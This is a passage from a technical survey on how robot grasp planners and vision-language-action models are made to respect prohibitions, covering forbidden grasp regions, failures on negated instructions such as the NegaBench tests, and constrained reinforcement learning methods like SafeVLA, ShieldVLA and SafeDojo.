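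On a real Fetch robot, with 20 objects and three tasks for each, the system identified the right part in 95 percent of trials and lifted the object by that part in 78.3 percent. Because it works from colour images, it can also avoid a barcode or a label, which a 3D shape doesn't reveal. Its weakness is that doubt about the location of a dangerous part makes the prohibition weaker, because the system scales each subtraction by the segmentation model's confidence. If the whole object has a value of 1 and the model is only 40 percent confident about the blade, the blade keeps a value of 0.6.

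*SAGP* (Ud Din and Hussain, 2026) uses a vision-language model to rate coarse zones of an object, such as its top, middle or protruding parts, as good, acceptable, bad or dangerous. Each grasp then gets a weighted score that combines these ratings with the grasp's geometry and how easily the arm can reach it. If the model's separate list of zones to avoid matches its ratings, the published weights give a grasp in a dangerous zone a score of at most 0 and one in an acceptable zone at least 0.35. The penalty therefore works like a ban as long as one candidate falls in an acceptable zone. If none does, the robot tries the highest-scoring grasp, even if it is in a dangerous zone.

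In simulation, this planner grasped the preferred zones more often than a planner that considered only geometry, but it avoided the forbidden zones slightly less often. Ud Din and Hussain attribute the lower avoidance rate to preferred zones that border forbidden ones.

*Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt with an explicit field for a forbidden grasp region. When a robot has to pull a cube with a hook, the region includes the hook's tip and curve, which must stay free to catch the cube. The software either removes candidate grasps in the region, which makes the prohibition a hard constraint, or only lowers their scores. The system improved results on a real Franka arm, but it also changed how the robot learned from failures, so the improvement can't be attributed to the forbidden regions alone.

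A user of graspit-py can list the regions where contact is allowed instead of the parts where it is forbidden. Such a list, like the Acrobot's permitted volume, protects parts that nobody thought to forbid. Enwerem and colleagues also check contact against the allowed regions when they rerun a grasp with small position errors, which they don't do for the keep-out boxes. These reruns reveal grasps that comply only when the hand is exactly in place.

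### Prohibitions learned in training

Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Affordance-Aware Robotic Dexterous Grasping with Human-like Priors*, build the prohibition into the training of a robot hand. Their system, AffordDex, shows GPT-4V six views of an object and asks it to name one part that the robot should not touch. Other models locate the part on the object's surface. During reinforcement learning in simulation, the policy loses points for every fingertip that comes within 3 cm of that part.

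The size of the penalty matters. AffordDex has a score for fingertips near the wrong part, where lower is better.

| Penalty weight | Score for wrong-part proximity | Grasp success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 89.1% |
| 10 | 4 | 89.2% |
| 20 | 0 | 87.1% |

The researchers chose a weight of 10, which gave the highest success rate but didn't eliminate the problem. These figures are for a policy given exact information about the object. A version using simulated depth cameras scored 10 on familiar objects and 15 on unfamiliar categories. The penalty covers only the fingertips, so the palm or the middle of a finger can touch the forbidden part without being penalized.

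AffordDex also assumes that each object has one part the robot should never touch, such as a knife's blade. But a person receiving a knife wants to take the handle, so the robot should hold the blade, as Chen, Avula and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects*. Their system lets the user say which part to leave free. *Intent-Handover* (2025) infers that part from the request. If someone wants to drill a hole, the robot takes the drill by its head and leaves the handle free. The software accepts a candidate grasp only if it lies outside the region the person will use.

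A learned policy can accept such changes if the forbidden region is one of its inputs. AffordDex's policy receives the marked points, so a different marking might redirect it, but Zhao and colleagues tested only the parts that GPT-4V had chosen. *ConGraspXL* lets a user mark a grasping region and a non-grasping region for each task. The user can also supply a reference hand pose, which overrides the regions when they conflict because it is more detailed. For safety, the prohibition should take priority, because a pose copied from a demonstration may put a finger on the blade, and the policy will aim for that pose even if the user has marked the blade as forbidden.

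## Instructions that say what not to do: the NegaBench tests

In tests from October 2026, π0.5 succeeded less than 3 percent of the time on instructions that say what not to do, like a request for a tool "but not the knife". Such instructions are the simplest way to forbid something, because a VLA accepts any written instruction and the user doesn't have to draw a box, mark a surface or write a formula.

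### How the "not" gets lost

A VLA gets its language ability from a vision-language model, and many such models handle negation badly. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions. CLIP had to pick the right caption from four, so guessing would have scored 25 percent. On one set of photos, it was right 82 percent of the time when the correct caption said something was in the picture, but only 3 percent of the time when it said something was absent.

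CLIP does worse than guessing because the word "not" has little effect on how it scores captions. Given a photo of a dog, it tends to score "This image does not include a dog" higher than "This image does not include a cat", because only the first mentions something in the photo. Alhamoud and colleagues trace this to the training captions, which rarely mention what a picture lacks. Further training on millions of generated captions with negations raised CLIP's accuracy on another set of photos from 39 to 54 percent.

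The models inside VLAs generate text instead of matching captions, but they can have the same weakness. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) found that 20 models answered questions about images much worse when the question contained a negation. As model size increased, performance first fell and then rose. How language models work may be part of the cause. According to *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), some parts of a model combine "not" and "amphibian" into a representation of "not an amphibian", while others take a shortcut from "amphibian" to "frog".

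Several common robot training sets contain so few negations that a model could ignore the word "not" throughout training and almost never make a mistake. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) examined the commands in these sets. RT-1 has more than 3.7 million commands but only 577 different ones, none with a negation. LIBERO has no negations either, and Language Table has 26 among more than 127,000 different commands.

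Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, measured the effect of negation on π0, the predecessor of π0.5. When they added phrases with "not" or "don't" about objects irrelevant to the task, success fell from 46.5 to 22.2 percent. The vision-language model that π0 is built on had shown considerable understanding of such instructions before robot training, which suggests that the training eroded some existing ability.

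### NegaBench

*Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents NegaBench, a benchmark built to test negated instructions more thoroughly. It has ten scenarios for a simulated two-armed robot, two for each of five kinds of exclusion.

| Exclusion | Example instruction | Allowed | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "Place any food except the chips on the plate" | Fries or hamburger | Chips |
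| Attribute | "Pick up the drink that is not red" | Green drink | Red drink |
| Comparison | "Pick the cup but not the nearest one" | Farthest cup | Nearest cup |
| Destination | "Pick up the tomato but do not place it into the box" | Plate | Box |
| Several at once | "Pick up a dumbbell, not the red one and not the biggest one" | Small black one | Big red one |

Each scenario also has affirmative instructions for the same scene, such as "pick up the drink that is green". If a robot can follow these but fails on the negated version, the cause is the wording, not the difficulty of the grasp. The benchmark has 25 affirmative and 13 negated tasks, with 100 attempts at each. A robot succeeds on a negated instruction only if it completes the task and respects every exclusion.

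The "several at once" group may be easier than it sounds. If the scene contains only the two dumbbells listed in the table, a robot needs to obey only one of the exclusions to pick the right dumbbell.

Li and colleagues first trained three VLAs on 1,560 affirmative demonstrations from these scenes. The third model, GR00T, comes from Nvidia.

| Model | Success, affirmative | Success, negated |
|---|---|---|
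| π0.5 | 92.77% | 2.60% |
| GR00T | 71.09% | 1.05% |
| π0 | 68.20% | 15.40% |

If π0.5 had ignored the exclusions and chosen at random between two options, it would have succeeded about 46 percent of the time. It scored far lower, like CLIP with its 3 percent. Either the robot reached for whatever object the instruction named, or the unfamiliar sentence disrupted its movements altogether. The published examples show robots taking the excluded object, which fits the first explanation, but Li and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

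π0's higher score doesn't necessarily mean that it understood more. In one of the two attribute scenarios, it succeeded in 52 percent of attempts with affirmative instructions and 52 percent with negated ones. A robot that paid no attention to the attribute and picked either object half the time would score about the same.

### Three remedies

Li and colleagues compared three ways to improve π0.5.

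| Method | Success, affirmative | Success, negated |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative demonstrations only | 92.77% | 2.60% |
| Second model rewrites the instruction | 71.58% | 55.70% |
| Negated demonstrations added | 91.41% | 88.60% |
| NegaAlign | 92.51% | 88.45% |

The first remedy puts another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, in front of π0.5, where it uses the camera image to rewrite negated instructions as affirmative ones. "Pick up the drink that is not red" became "pick up the green drink", and success on the attribute tasks reached 94 percent. But "place any food except the chips on the plate" became "place any food on the plate", which deletes the prohibition, and the model left the instruction about the red dumbbell unchanged. It also processed affirmative instructions, which probably explains why success on those fell by 21 points.

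This is a weak test of rewriting, because the rewriter had only 2 billion parameters. It also produced a new command for each batch of π0.5's movements, so the target could change partway through a task. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) rewrites each instruction only once, following 10 to 20 rules that a language model derived from which wordings had worked in earlier attempts. On tasks not used to derive the rules, this gave a relative increase of 16 to 27 percent in π0's success rate. The paper didn't test negation, but a similar rewriter might do much better than Qwen on NegaBench. Rewriting also produces a sentence that a person or a rule checker can inspect before the arm moves.

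The second remedy is to train the model on demonstrations of the negated tasks. With 800 such demonstrations added to the training data, π0.5 succeeded on 88.60 percent of attempts at negated tasks. This is the most direct method, but every new exclusion may need its own demonstrations.

NegaAlign, Li and colleagues' own method, did almost as well on π0.5 without any negated demonstrations. It adds small layers to a VLA that has already learned the affirmative tasks and trains only those layers, which hold 11.6 million of the model's 3.7 billion parameters. Training took 4.6 hours, compared with 179.9 hours for the second remedy, but the 4.6 hours apparently don't include the affirmative training that NegaAlign builds on, so the comparison favors NegaAlign. On the other two models, negated demonstrations did better, by 11 points for GR00T and 8 for π0.

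### How NegaAlign works

A VLA treats each piece of a word and each patch of the camera image as a token, represented by a long list of numbers. In the network's layers, attention updates each token's numbers using information from other tokens. The part of the network that generates movements then uses these updated numbers.

To find out how words influence the movements, Li and colleagues compared the network's actions for an allowed and an excluded instruction in the same scene. The difference stayed almost the same when they blocked the movement generator's attention to the word tokens in the deeper layers, but it nearly vanished when they blocked the image tokens' attention to the word tokens. The words therefore act on the movement mainly by changing how the network represents the image, so an exclusion has to change the image tokens to change what the arm does.

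NegaAlign's training uses groups of human-written instructions. One group contains "place any food except the chips on the plate", separate instructions for the two allowed foods (fries and hamburger), and one for the excluded food (chips). The software takes an image from an existing demonstration, such as one of the robot serving the hamburger, and runs the network on it with different instructions from the group.

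The added layers change the word tokens. In π0.5 there are eight of them, in the middle of the network. Each one condenses the instruction into 256 numbers, of which 224 represent its content and 32 indicate whether it contains a negation. From the content c, a small network predicts r, the content of an allowed instruction. The layer uses the difference r − c to calculate a shift Δh for each word token h, and the new token is

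h′ = h + gΔh

The gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer calculates from the other 32 numbers. Training pushes it towards 1 for negated instructions and towards 0 for affirmative ones. At g = 0.02, for example, the layer applies only 2 percent of the shift, so an affirmative instruction passes through almost unchanged.

The second part of the training, called visual alignment, carries the change over to the image:

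1. The original network processes the image twice, once with the hamburger instruction and once with the chips instruction.
2. The software finds the image tokens that differ most between the two. In the middle layers, these are mostly patches that show the relevant objects.
3. The modified network processes the same image with "any food except the chips".
4. The software adjusts the added layers so that the chosen image tokens become more like those from the hamburger instruction.

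The network thus learns to represent the scene as if someone had asked for the hamburger. It can already serve a hamburger, so the training doesn't involve any arm movements.

Both parts are necessary. Without visual alignment, success on negated instructions fell from 88.45 to 21.35 percent, which agrees with the attention test. When Li and colleagues replaced the added layers with simpler ones without a gate, success on negated instructions was still 86.65 percent, but success on affirmative instructions fell to 40.52 percent because the network also altered ordinary requests.

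### Trials on a real arm

Li and colleagues also tested π0.5 on an xArm, a commercial robot arm, in five household tasks. They trained it on 500 affirmative demonstrations, then ran 50 trials of each negated instruction with and without NegaAlign.

| Exclusion | Successes, π0.5 alone | Successes, NegaAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Don't mix the meat and vegetables | 9 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| No socks in the laundry basket | 4 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
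| Leave the diamond on the table | 1 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| No steel bowl in the microwave | 0 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Don't hand over the knife | 17 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| All | 12.4% | 88.8% |

Affirmative success barely changed, from 91.6 percent before NegaAlign to 90.8 percent after. The robot still handed over the knife in 21 of 25 trials when someone asked for it, so NegaAlign had not simply taught it to avoid knives. The extra layers added about 13 milliseconds to each calculation.

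These are large improvements, but about one in nine negated trials still failed. The knife task, where a mistake could injure someone, failed most often, in about a quarter of its trials.

A failed trial isn't always a violation. A robot that drops the spoon gets the same score as one that hands over the knife, and Li and colleagues don't report the two separately. With NegaAlign, the robot failed to hand over the spoon in 2 of 25 trials when someone asked for it by name. At that rate, clumsiness would explain very roughly 4 of the 13 failures in the knife task. The robot may have handed over the knife in many of the other nine, but this can't be confirmed from the published counts. In one of the simulated comparison scenarios, success was 85 percent for affirmative instructions and 58 percent for negated ones, which also suggests that the robot often chose wrongly.

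Other benchmarks report violations separately from failures. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) gives a rate for each kind of violation, such as using too much force or tilting a held object too far. These rates are more useful for testing a prohibition than a single rate that combines failures and violations.

### New wording

NegaAlign adapts a robot to a given set of negated instructions. The paper's appendix lists the 13 sentences used for training in simulation and the five used for the xArm, and the tests use the same sentences. Li and colleagues report no test with a new wording or a new exclusion.

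The added layers may therefore have learned what each sentence stands for without learning how "not" or "except" changes a sentence in general. Eleven of the 13 simulated sentences have only one allowed alternative. A network could learn that "the drink that is not red" means the green drink, and then have no basis for choosing between a red drink and a blue one. The results are also compatible with a more general ability, but nobody has shown that the network has one.

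Small changes in wording can greatly affect what these models do. Watts and Cui found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2 percent of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". A model might fail similarly if a user says "anything but the chips" instead of "any food except the chips". A simple check would be to train NegaAlign on some of the sentences and test it on the rest, along with several paraphrases of each.

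### When nothing is allowed

Every NegaBench scene contains at least one allowed option. In a real kitchen, the knife may be the only tool on the table, and a robot told to bring a tool other than the knife should then stay still. NegaAlign's training never covers this case, because it always steers the network towards some allowed action.

VLAs seem especially bad at staying still when they should. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six trained models an empty instruction in simulation. All six started moving in every episode, and five completed an unrequested task in 30.5 to 94 percent of episodes. None stayed still when the instruction began with "if no task is given do not move". When the instruction described an impossible action, two versions of GR00T often completed a different task.

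The likely reason is again the training data, in which every instruction comes with a movement. Jang and colleagues tried adding examples in which the robot holds still. The retrained model no longer completed tasks when the instruction was empty or meaningless, but it didn't reliably keep the arm still. It also continued to start moving when the instruction was impossible. A check outside the model worked better for empty and meaningless instructions. It compares the first movements the model proposes with those it would propose for an empty instruction, and keeps the arm still if they are nearly the same. This worked for five of the six models. But it wouldn't catch a robot reaching for the knife if the word "knife" changed the proposed movement.

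### Choosing an object and keeping clear of it

All the exclusions in NegaBench concern the outcome, such as which object to take or where to put it, so a rewriter can replace them with affirmative instructions. For example, "pick up the drink that is not red" becomes "pick up the green drink". The only thing this change could lose is a warning about the red drink, but neither version tells the arm to stay away from it on the way to the green one. A prohibition such as "don't pass over the laptop" can't be replaced this way because it applies to the whole movement.

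*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions about which path to take. A simulated robot had to pick up a carrot with a barrier on one side of it, and the instruction said which side was open. The robot completed the task in 52 of 360 attempts, passing over the barrier in all 52. Some of the models tested had received extra training on descriptions of movements such as "move left". This training helped them follow simple directions, and they moved the right way in about 84 percent of episodes, but it didn't help them get around the barrier.

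The test was hard because the barrier was invisible in the camera image and the models could rely only on the text. It also didn't include NegaAlign, and its instructions were affirmative. But it gives little reason to expect that a VLA that has learned to leave the red drink on the table will also avoid knocking it over with its elbow. The robot still needs an external filter that checks its movements to prevent that.

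## Reinforcement learning: prohibitions as penalties and as cost limits

Reinforcement learning can teach a VLA to keep the arm clear of things. The robot attempts a task many times, usually in simulation, receives a score for each attempt, and adjusts its policy to make high-scoring movements more likely. A designer who wants to forbid something can subtract points for it or limit how often it may happen on average.

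### The price of touching the glass

The simplest method uses a fixed penalty p. If R is the task reward from one run and C the number of violations in it, training maximizes

E[R] − p E[C]

where E means the average over many runs. The penalty works like a path cost in motion planning, except that it applies to a policy's average behaviour instead of to a single path.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a mug that stands beside a wine glass, and training can produce only three policies. A fast one earns 10 points and touches the glass in 20 percent of runs. A slow one earns 8 points and touches it in 2 percent. The third refuses the task, so it earns nothing and never touches the glass.

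| Penalty per touch | Fast | Slow | Refuse | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | Fast |
| 10 | 8 | 7.8 | 0 | Fast |
| 20 | 6 | 7.6 | 0 | Slow |
| 400 | −70 | 0 | 0 | Slow or refuse |
| 500 | −90 | −2 | 0 | Refuse |

The slow policy earns 2 fewer points than the fast one but avoids 0.18 touches per run, so it scores higher only if the penalty per touch is more than 2/0.18 = 11.1. Refusal scores higher than the slow policy only if the penalty is above 8/0.02 = 400. At any penalty between those values, the slow policy scores highest, and the robot still touches the glass once in 50 runs.

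Both thresholds depend on the task reward. Multiplying the task reward by ten, perhaps to speed up learning, raises the thresholds to 111 and 4,000. A penalty of 50, which used to select the slow policy, now selects the fast one, even though protecting the glass is just as important as before.

### A budget instead of a price

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) lets the designer set the tolerated amount of harm directly. Training maximizes

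E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the cost (often 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise), and d is the budget. The discount factor γ is slightly less than 1 and gives later events less weight. At γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps from now counts about 37 percent as much as one now.

The usual way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian method. It trains the policy with a penalty λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts λ after each round of training:

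λ ← max(0, λ + α(C̄ − d))

Here C̄ is the average cost in that round and α sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises when C̄ is above the limit and falls when it is below.

In the mug example, suppose there is no discounting, the budget allows touches in 5 percent of runs, λ starts at 0 and α = 20. Assume also that the robot always uses the best policy for the current λ. It begins with the fast policy, which exceeds the budget by 0.15, so λ rises by 3 a round. After four rounds λ is 12 and the robot switches to the slow policy. That policy is 0.03 under budget, so λ falls by 0.6 a round until it drops below 11.1 and the robot switches back to the fast policy. The cycle then repeats, with one fast round for every five slow ones.

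Using the fast policy in one run out of six and the slow policy in the rest is also the mathematical optimum. The robot then touches the glass in (20 + 5 × 2)/6 = 5 percent of runs and earns 8.33 points on average, a third of a point more than with the slow policy alone. Two thirds of the touches happen in the fast runs.

An expected-cost limit therefore does not prohibit violations. If violations earn reward, the best policy commits them as often as the limit allows. Multiplying the task reward by ten no longer changes the best policy, which is an improvement on a fixed penalty, but tightening the limit soon forces the robot to refuse the task. It must refuse half the time at a limit of 1 percent and always at a limit of zero, because even the slow policy carries some risk.

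Researchers have compared these methods on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei published at OpenAI in 2019. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that ordinary reinforcement learning earned high rewards but broke the safety limits, and that Lagrangian methods kept to the limits more consistently than constrained policy optimization, which tries to keep every policy update within them. Neither method guarantees that any individual run is safe, and errors in estimating the cost can put even the average cost over the limit.

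### SafeVLA

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the Lagrangian method to VLAs. They started with SPOC, a model trained by imitation to control a mobile robot with an arm in simulated homes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The simulator assigned a cost to five kinds of violation.

| Rule | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|
| Corner | Colliding in a narrow space |
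| Blind spot | Hitting something that was in view earlier but no longer is |
| Fragile collection | Disturbing an object in a dense cluster |
| Critical point | Disturbing an object in a precarious position |
| Dangerous equipment | Touching anything on a list of hazards, such as a handsaw |

The checks rely on the simulator's exact data about the scene. To find precariously placed objects, for example, the simulator pushes every object slightly, records which ones move, and restores the scene. Each violation adds a cost of 1, whether the robot bumps into a door frame or touches a saw. When a rule depends on a sequence of events, the cost is added only at the last step, so the learning algorithm has to infer which earlier action caused the violation.

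Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20 percent of the cost reached by FLaRe, a method that trains the same kind of model with reinforcement learning for task success alone. For the navigation task, the budget was about 2.3 violations per run. The multiplier λ started at 0.001, and the software divided each policy update by 1 + λ to keep training stable. At λ = 1, reward and cost have equal weight, and at λ = 9, cost has nine tenths of the weight.

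The main comparison includes FLaRe and a version of it that subtracts the safety costs from the reward as a penalty. "Cost" is the average number of violations per run.

| System | Navigate: success | Navigate: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe | 82.2% | 12.36 | 91.2% | 7.08 | 60.5% | 43.36 |
| FLaRe with penalty | 75.0% | 4.76 | 91.8% | 7.50 | 45.0% | 18.19 |
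| SafeVLA | 86.5% | 1.85 | 92.8% | 0.37 | 63.7% | 8.08 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA's total cost was 84 percent lower than FLaRe's, and it succeeded slightly more often. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, because both versions of FLaRe started from the same imitation-trained model as SafeVLA and trained for at least as many steps (15 million for the two simpler tasks and 25 million for fetching). The paper also compares SafeVLA with models trained in other ways, but calls those comparisons unfair.

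The penalty version of FLaRe may have had a badly chosen penalty, so Zhang and colleagues also trained SafeVLA with several fixed penalties. None of the resulting policies that met the cost limit succeeded as often as the one trained with an adjustable multiplier, which is better evidence for the Lagrangian method than the comparison with FLaRe.

The training scenes also mattered a great deal, because a cost limit can only teach a robot to avoid accidents that happen in training. When the robot trained in simple one-room scenes without the five hazards, its navigation cost was 5.01, slightly worse than FLaRe with a penalty, and its success rate fell to 64.5 percent.

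In a further test, the robot attempted tasks that it could almost never complete. FLaRe averaged 71.68 violations per run, often by colliding with the same things repeatedly, while SafeVLA averaged 2.20. SafeVLA tended to explore for a while and then stop moving.

### What a total budget leaves out

The navigation costs look different when they are broken down by rule.

| Rule | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
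|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile collection | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.020 | 0.065 |

SafeVLA touched dangerous equipment about three times as often as FLaRe, although Zhang and colleagues describe the results as an improvement in every category. The counts are small. If the figures come from the 200 navigation test runs, as the totals suggest, SafeVLA had 13 violations and FLaRe had 4, and one run with repeated contact could account for the difference. Still, the training would not have prevented such an increase, because the software adds the five costs together and compares the sum with one budget. A robot that bumps into corners less often can therefore touch a saw more often without exceeding the budget. A CMDP can have a separate budget for each rule, which would suit dangerous equipment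 better.

The paper also tests five rules that GPT-4 proposed after training, such as not knocking objects over and not hitting walls. The cost of breaking them was 11.14 with FLaRe and 0.53 with SafeVLA, which the researchers take as evidence that SafeVLA learned general caution. But the original rules covered more than 95 percent of the violations of each new rule, so this was hardly a test of new prohibitions.

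Zhang and colleagues also ran the pick-up policy on a real two-armed robot. They report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no success or collision rates for the real robot.

### ShieldVLA: reward only where the robot is safe

SafeVLA trains with the same multiplier λ whether the robot is in the middle of an empty room or about to hit a shelf. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue that this makes robots too cautious overall and still allows occasional serious violations. They instead estimate, for each moment in training, whether the robot can still stay safe.

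As in some learned safety filters, the estimate comes from reachability analysis. A neural network called a critic estimates Q, the smallest safety margin the robot will have if it takes the proposed action and then acts as safely as possible. If Q is above a small threshold, the training update uses only the task reward. If Q is below the threshold, the task reward has no effect, however large it is, and the update changes the action in whichever direction raises Q.

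The critic is trained on a safety margin for each camera image. Nobody has measured these margins, so a vision-language model rates each image on several questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. The software combines the ratings and calibrates them against one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

Tayal and Nambi gave every system the same starting model and the same amount of training. They counted a run as a success only if the robot completed the task without a violation.

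| Task | Clean success, SafeVLA | Clean success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate in a home | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Fetch in a home | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Reach past an obstacle with a Franka arm | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

SafeVLA succeeds less often under the stricter definition. Zhang and colleagues reported 86.5 percent success in navigation at almost the same average cost. Roughly a quarter of all runs therefore probably reached the goal with at least one violation, although the two papers trained their models separately.

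Tayal and Nambi tested whether the switch between reward and safety made the difference by keeping the critic but using it as an ordinary penalty on a small wheeled robot. Clean success was 33 percent with the penalty and 54 percent with the switch, and the cost was 7.80 and 6.90, respectively. The switch mainly improved task completion, which fits their argument that applying a penalty everywhere makes a robot too cautious.

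ShieldVLA uses its critic only during training and has no shield when the robot is working. Even the improved policy broke a rule or failed the task in about half of the fetching runs.

### SafeDojo: collisions in predicted video

A robot that learns from violations has to commit some, so it cannot be trained in a real kitchen. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains the policy inside a world model, a neural network that predicts the video a camera would record if the robot made a given movement.

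The policy is OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available VLA. It proposes 16 movements for the same scene and instruction, and the world model predicts a video of each. One network scores the predicted images for task success, and another estimates the probability of a collision at each step. A movement's cost is the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities. The software then measures how far each movement's reward and cost lie from the average of the group, and gives the movement an overall score of

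A = A_reward − η A_cost

where η is a Lagrange multiplier. Training makes movements with high scores more likely.

The system still needs examples of collisions to learn from. Training for each group of tasks used 1,500 recordings from an ordinary simulator, half of them with collisions. The demonstrations on the real robot were all collision-free.

The method was tested with obstacles near the target on SafeLIBERO, the benchmark also used to evaluate the AEGIS safety filter. All four systems below start from the same model.

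| System | Success | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| Imitation with the AEGIS filter | 32.4% | 28.5% |
| SafeVLA's method | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% |

SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA comes from completing more tasks. Both systems had collisions in 17 percent of the tasks they completed, compared with 25 percent for imitation alone and 12 percent for AEGIS. When the researchers moved the obstacles into the robot's path, a layout absent from training, SafeDojo and SafeVLA each completed just under 50 percent of tasks without a collision.

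The poor result for AEGIS is surprising because the filter raised π0.5's success rate in Hu and colleagues' tests. The filter's corrections may disrupt OpenVLA-OFT more than π0.5, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

SafeDojo's results depended heavily on the starting value of its adjustable multiplier, η, even though an adjustable multiplier should spare the designer from choosing a penalty. On one task, the collision-free success rate was 38 percent when η started at 0.1, 58 percent at 0.2 and 26 percent at 0.6. Training included at most 100 updates, too few to correct a bad starting value. Replacing the adjustable multiplier with a fixed one lowered the collision-free success rate on that task only from 48 to 46 percent.

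The budget also applies to predicted collisions, not actual ones. With the best starting value, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget of 0.2. But the robot completed the task in 74 percent of attempts and did so without a collision in 58 percent, so in 16 percent it succeeded but collided. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting the budget in the world model doesn't show that the robot meets it in use.

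On a real Franka arm, the policy succeeded in 76 percent of trials across five tasks, and in 70 percent without a collision. Both averages were the best of any method compared, though the researchers advise caution because they ran few trials.

### Warnings that don't warn

Collision costs usually arrive at the moment of impact, too late to prevent it. A model that looks at the camera image might detect the danger earlier. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested this idea in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, using simulated cars instead of robot arms. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to compare each image with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". A good match with a description of safe driving added to the reward, while a good match with a description of danger was supposed to raise the Lagrange multiplier.

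A catastrophe here means a run whose cost exceeds four times the budget. In the hardest driving environment, with the most traffic and the largest map, the CLIP signals lowered the catastrophe rate from 31.6 to 19.4 percent. The rate did not detectably change in the medium environment, and it rose from 14.0 to 32.7 percent in the easiest. The size of the improvement in the hardest environment is imprecise, because two sets of policies trained there with the same settings differed by about 8 points.

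On a simulated racetrack, Tetteh and Fleming found no rise in CLIP's danger scores in the 40 steps before each collision, so the scores gave no early warning. They also had almost no effect on the multiplier λ. Even a useful warning would have been lost, because the software averages the scores over a whole round of training before adjusting λ, which removes any information about whether a score rose before or after a crash.

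Some of the improvement may have come from the robot driving less. In the hardest environment, 28.6 percent of runs with CLIP had no cost but very little reward, compared with 5.2 percent of runs without it. On the racetrack, where no policy completed the first stage of the route, costs were lower mostly because the robot drove shorter distances. A robot that barely moves can meet almost any cost limit, so a cost figure means little without a success rate.

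### Cutting off the reward

A designer can also reduce the reward when the robot violates a constraint, instead of adding a cost. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. The robot must walk over rough ground in lunar gravity and move its gripper to a target. At each step, the software multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ, where δ grows with the violation. For soft constraints, such as limits on joint speed and foot slippage, δ is at most 0.25. If the robot violates a hard constraint, for example by falling over or hitting something with the arm, δ is 1 and the robot receives no more reward in that run.

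This method can reward a robot for breaking a constraint. Designers usually subtract points for wasted power and jerky movements, and the multiplication shrinks those penalties along with the reward. Suppose a violent movement earns 5 points for the task but loses 8 for its power use, for a total of −3. If it also breaks a hard constraint, its score becomes 0, so breaking the constraint gains the robot 3 points in that step. This is likely to happen in practice because violent movements use a lot of power and also tend to break constraints.

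Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues solve this by never subtracting anything. Instead of a penalty for power use ψ, the robot receives a bonus of

e^(−ψ/μ)

where μ is a constant. The bonus is 1 when the robot uses no power and approaches 0 as it uses more. Every part of the reward is then zero or positive, so cutting it can only lower the score. In simulation, the trained robot broke no hard constraints, and it spent as little as a tenth as much time violating soft ones as an unconstrained robot did.

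A hard constraint of this kind removes the reward for a plan that is sure to violate it, but the robot may still choose a plan that risks a violation. Suppose that touching the wine glass cancels the whole reward for fetching the mug. The fast policy then earns 10 in 80 percent of runs, an average of 8, while the slow policy earns 8 in 98 percent of runs, an average of 7.84. The fast policy still has the higher average, even though it touches the glass in one run out of five.

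### Safe training and safe use

Kim and colleagues define "safe reinforcement learning" as respecting constraints during learning or deployment. A method can respect them in one phase but not the other.

Lagrangian methods are not safe during training. SafeVLA's multiplier starts near zero, so violations carry almost no penalty at first. Its cost usually fell below the limit within about a million steps. A run lasts at most 600 steps, so a million steps is at least about 1,700 runs. At more than 2.3 violations per run, those runs would include about 4,000 violations or more. These are harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would have badly damaged the kitchen.

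*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) shows how to protect the robot during training. A separate mechanism overrides actions that look too dangerous, and the robot learns to avoid being overridden. In simulated tasks, this method had far fewer violations during training than two CMDP methods, and its final policies still earned high rewards.

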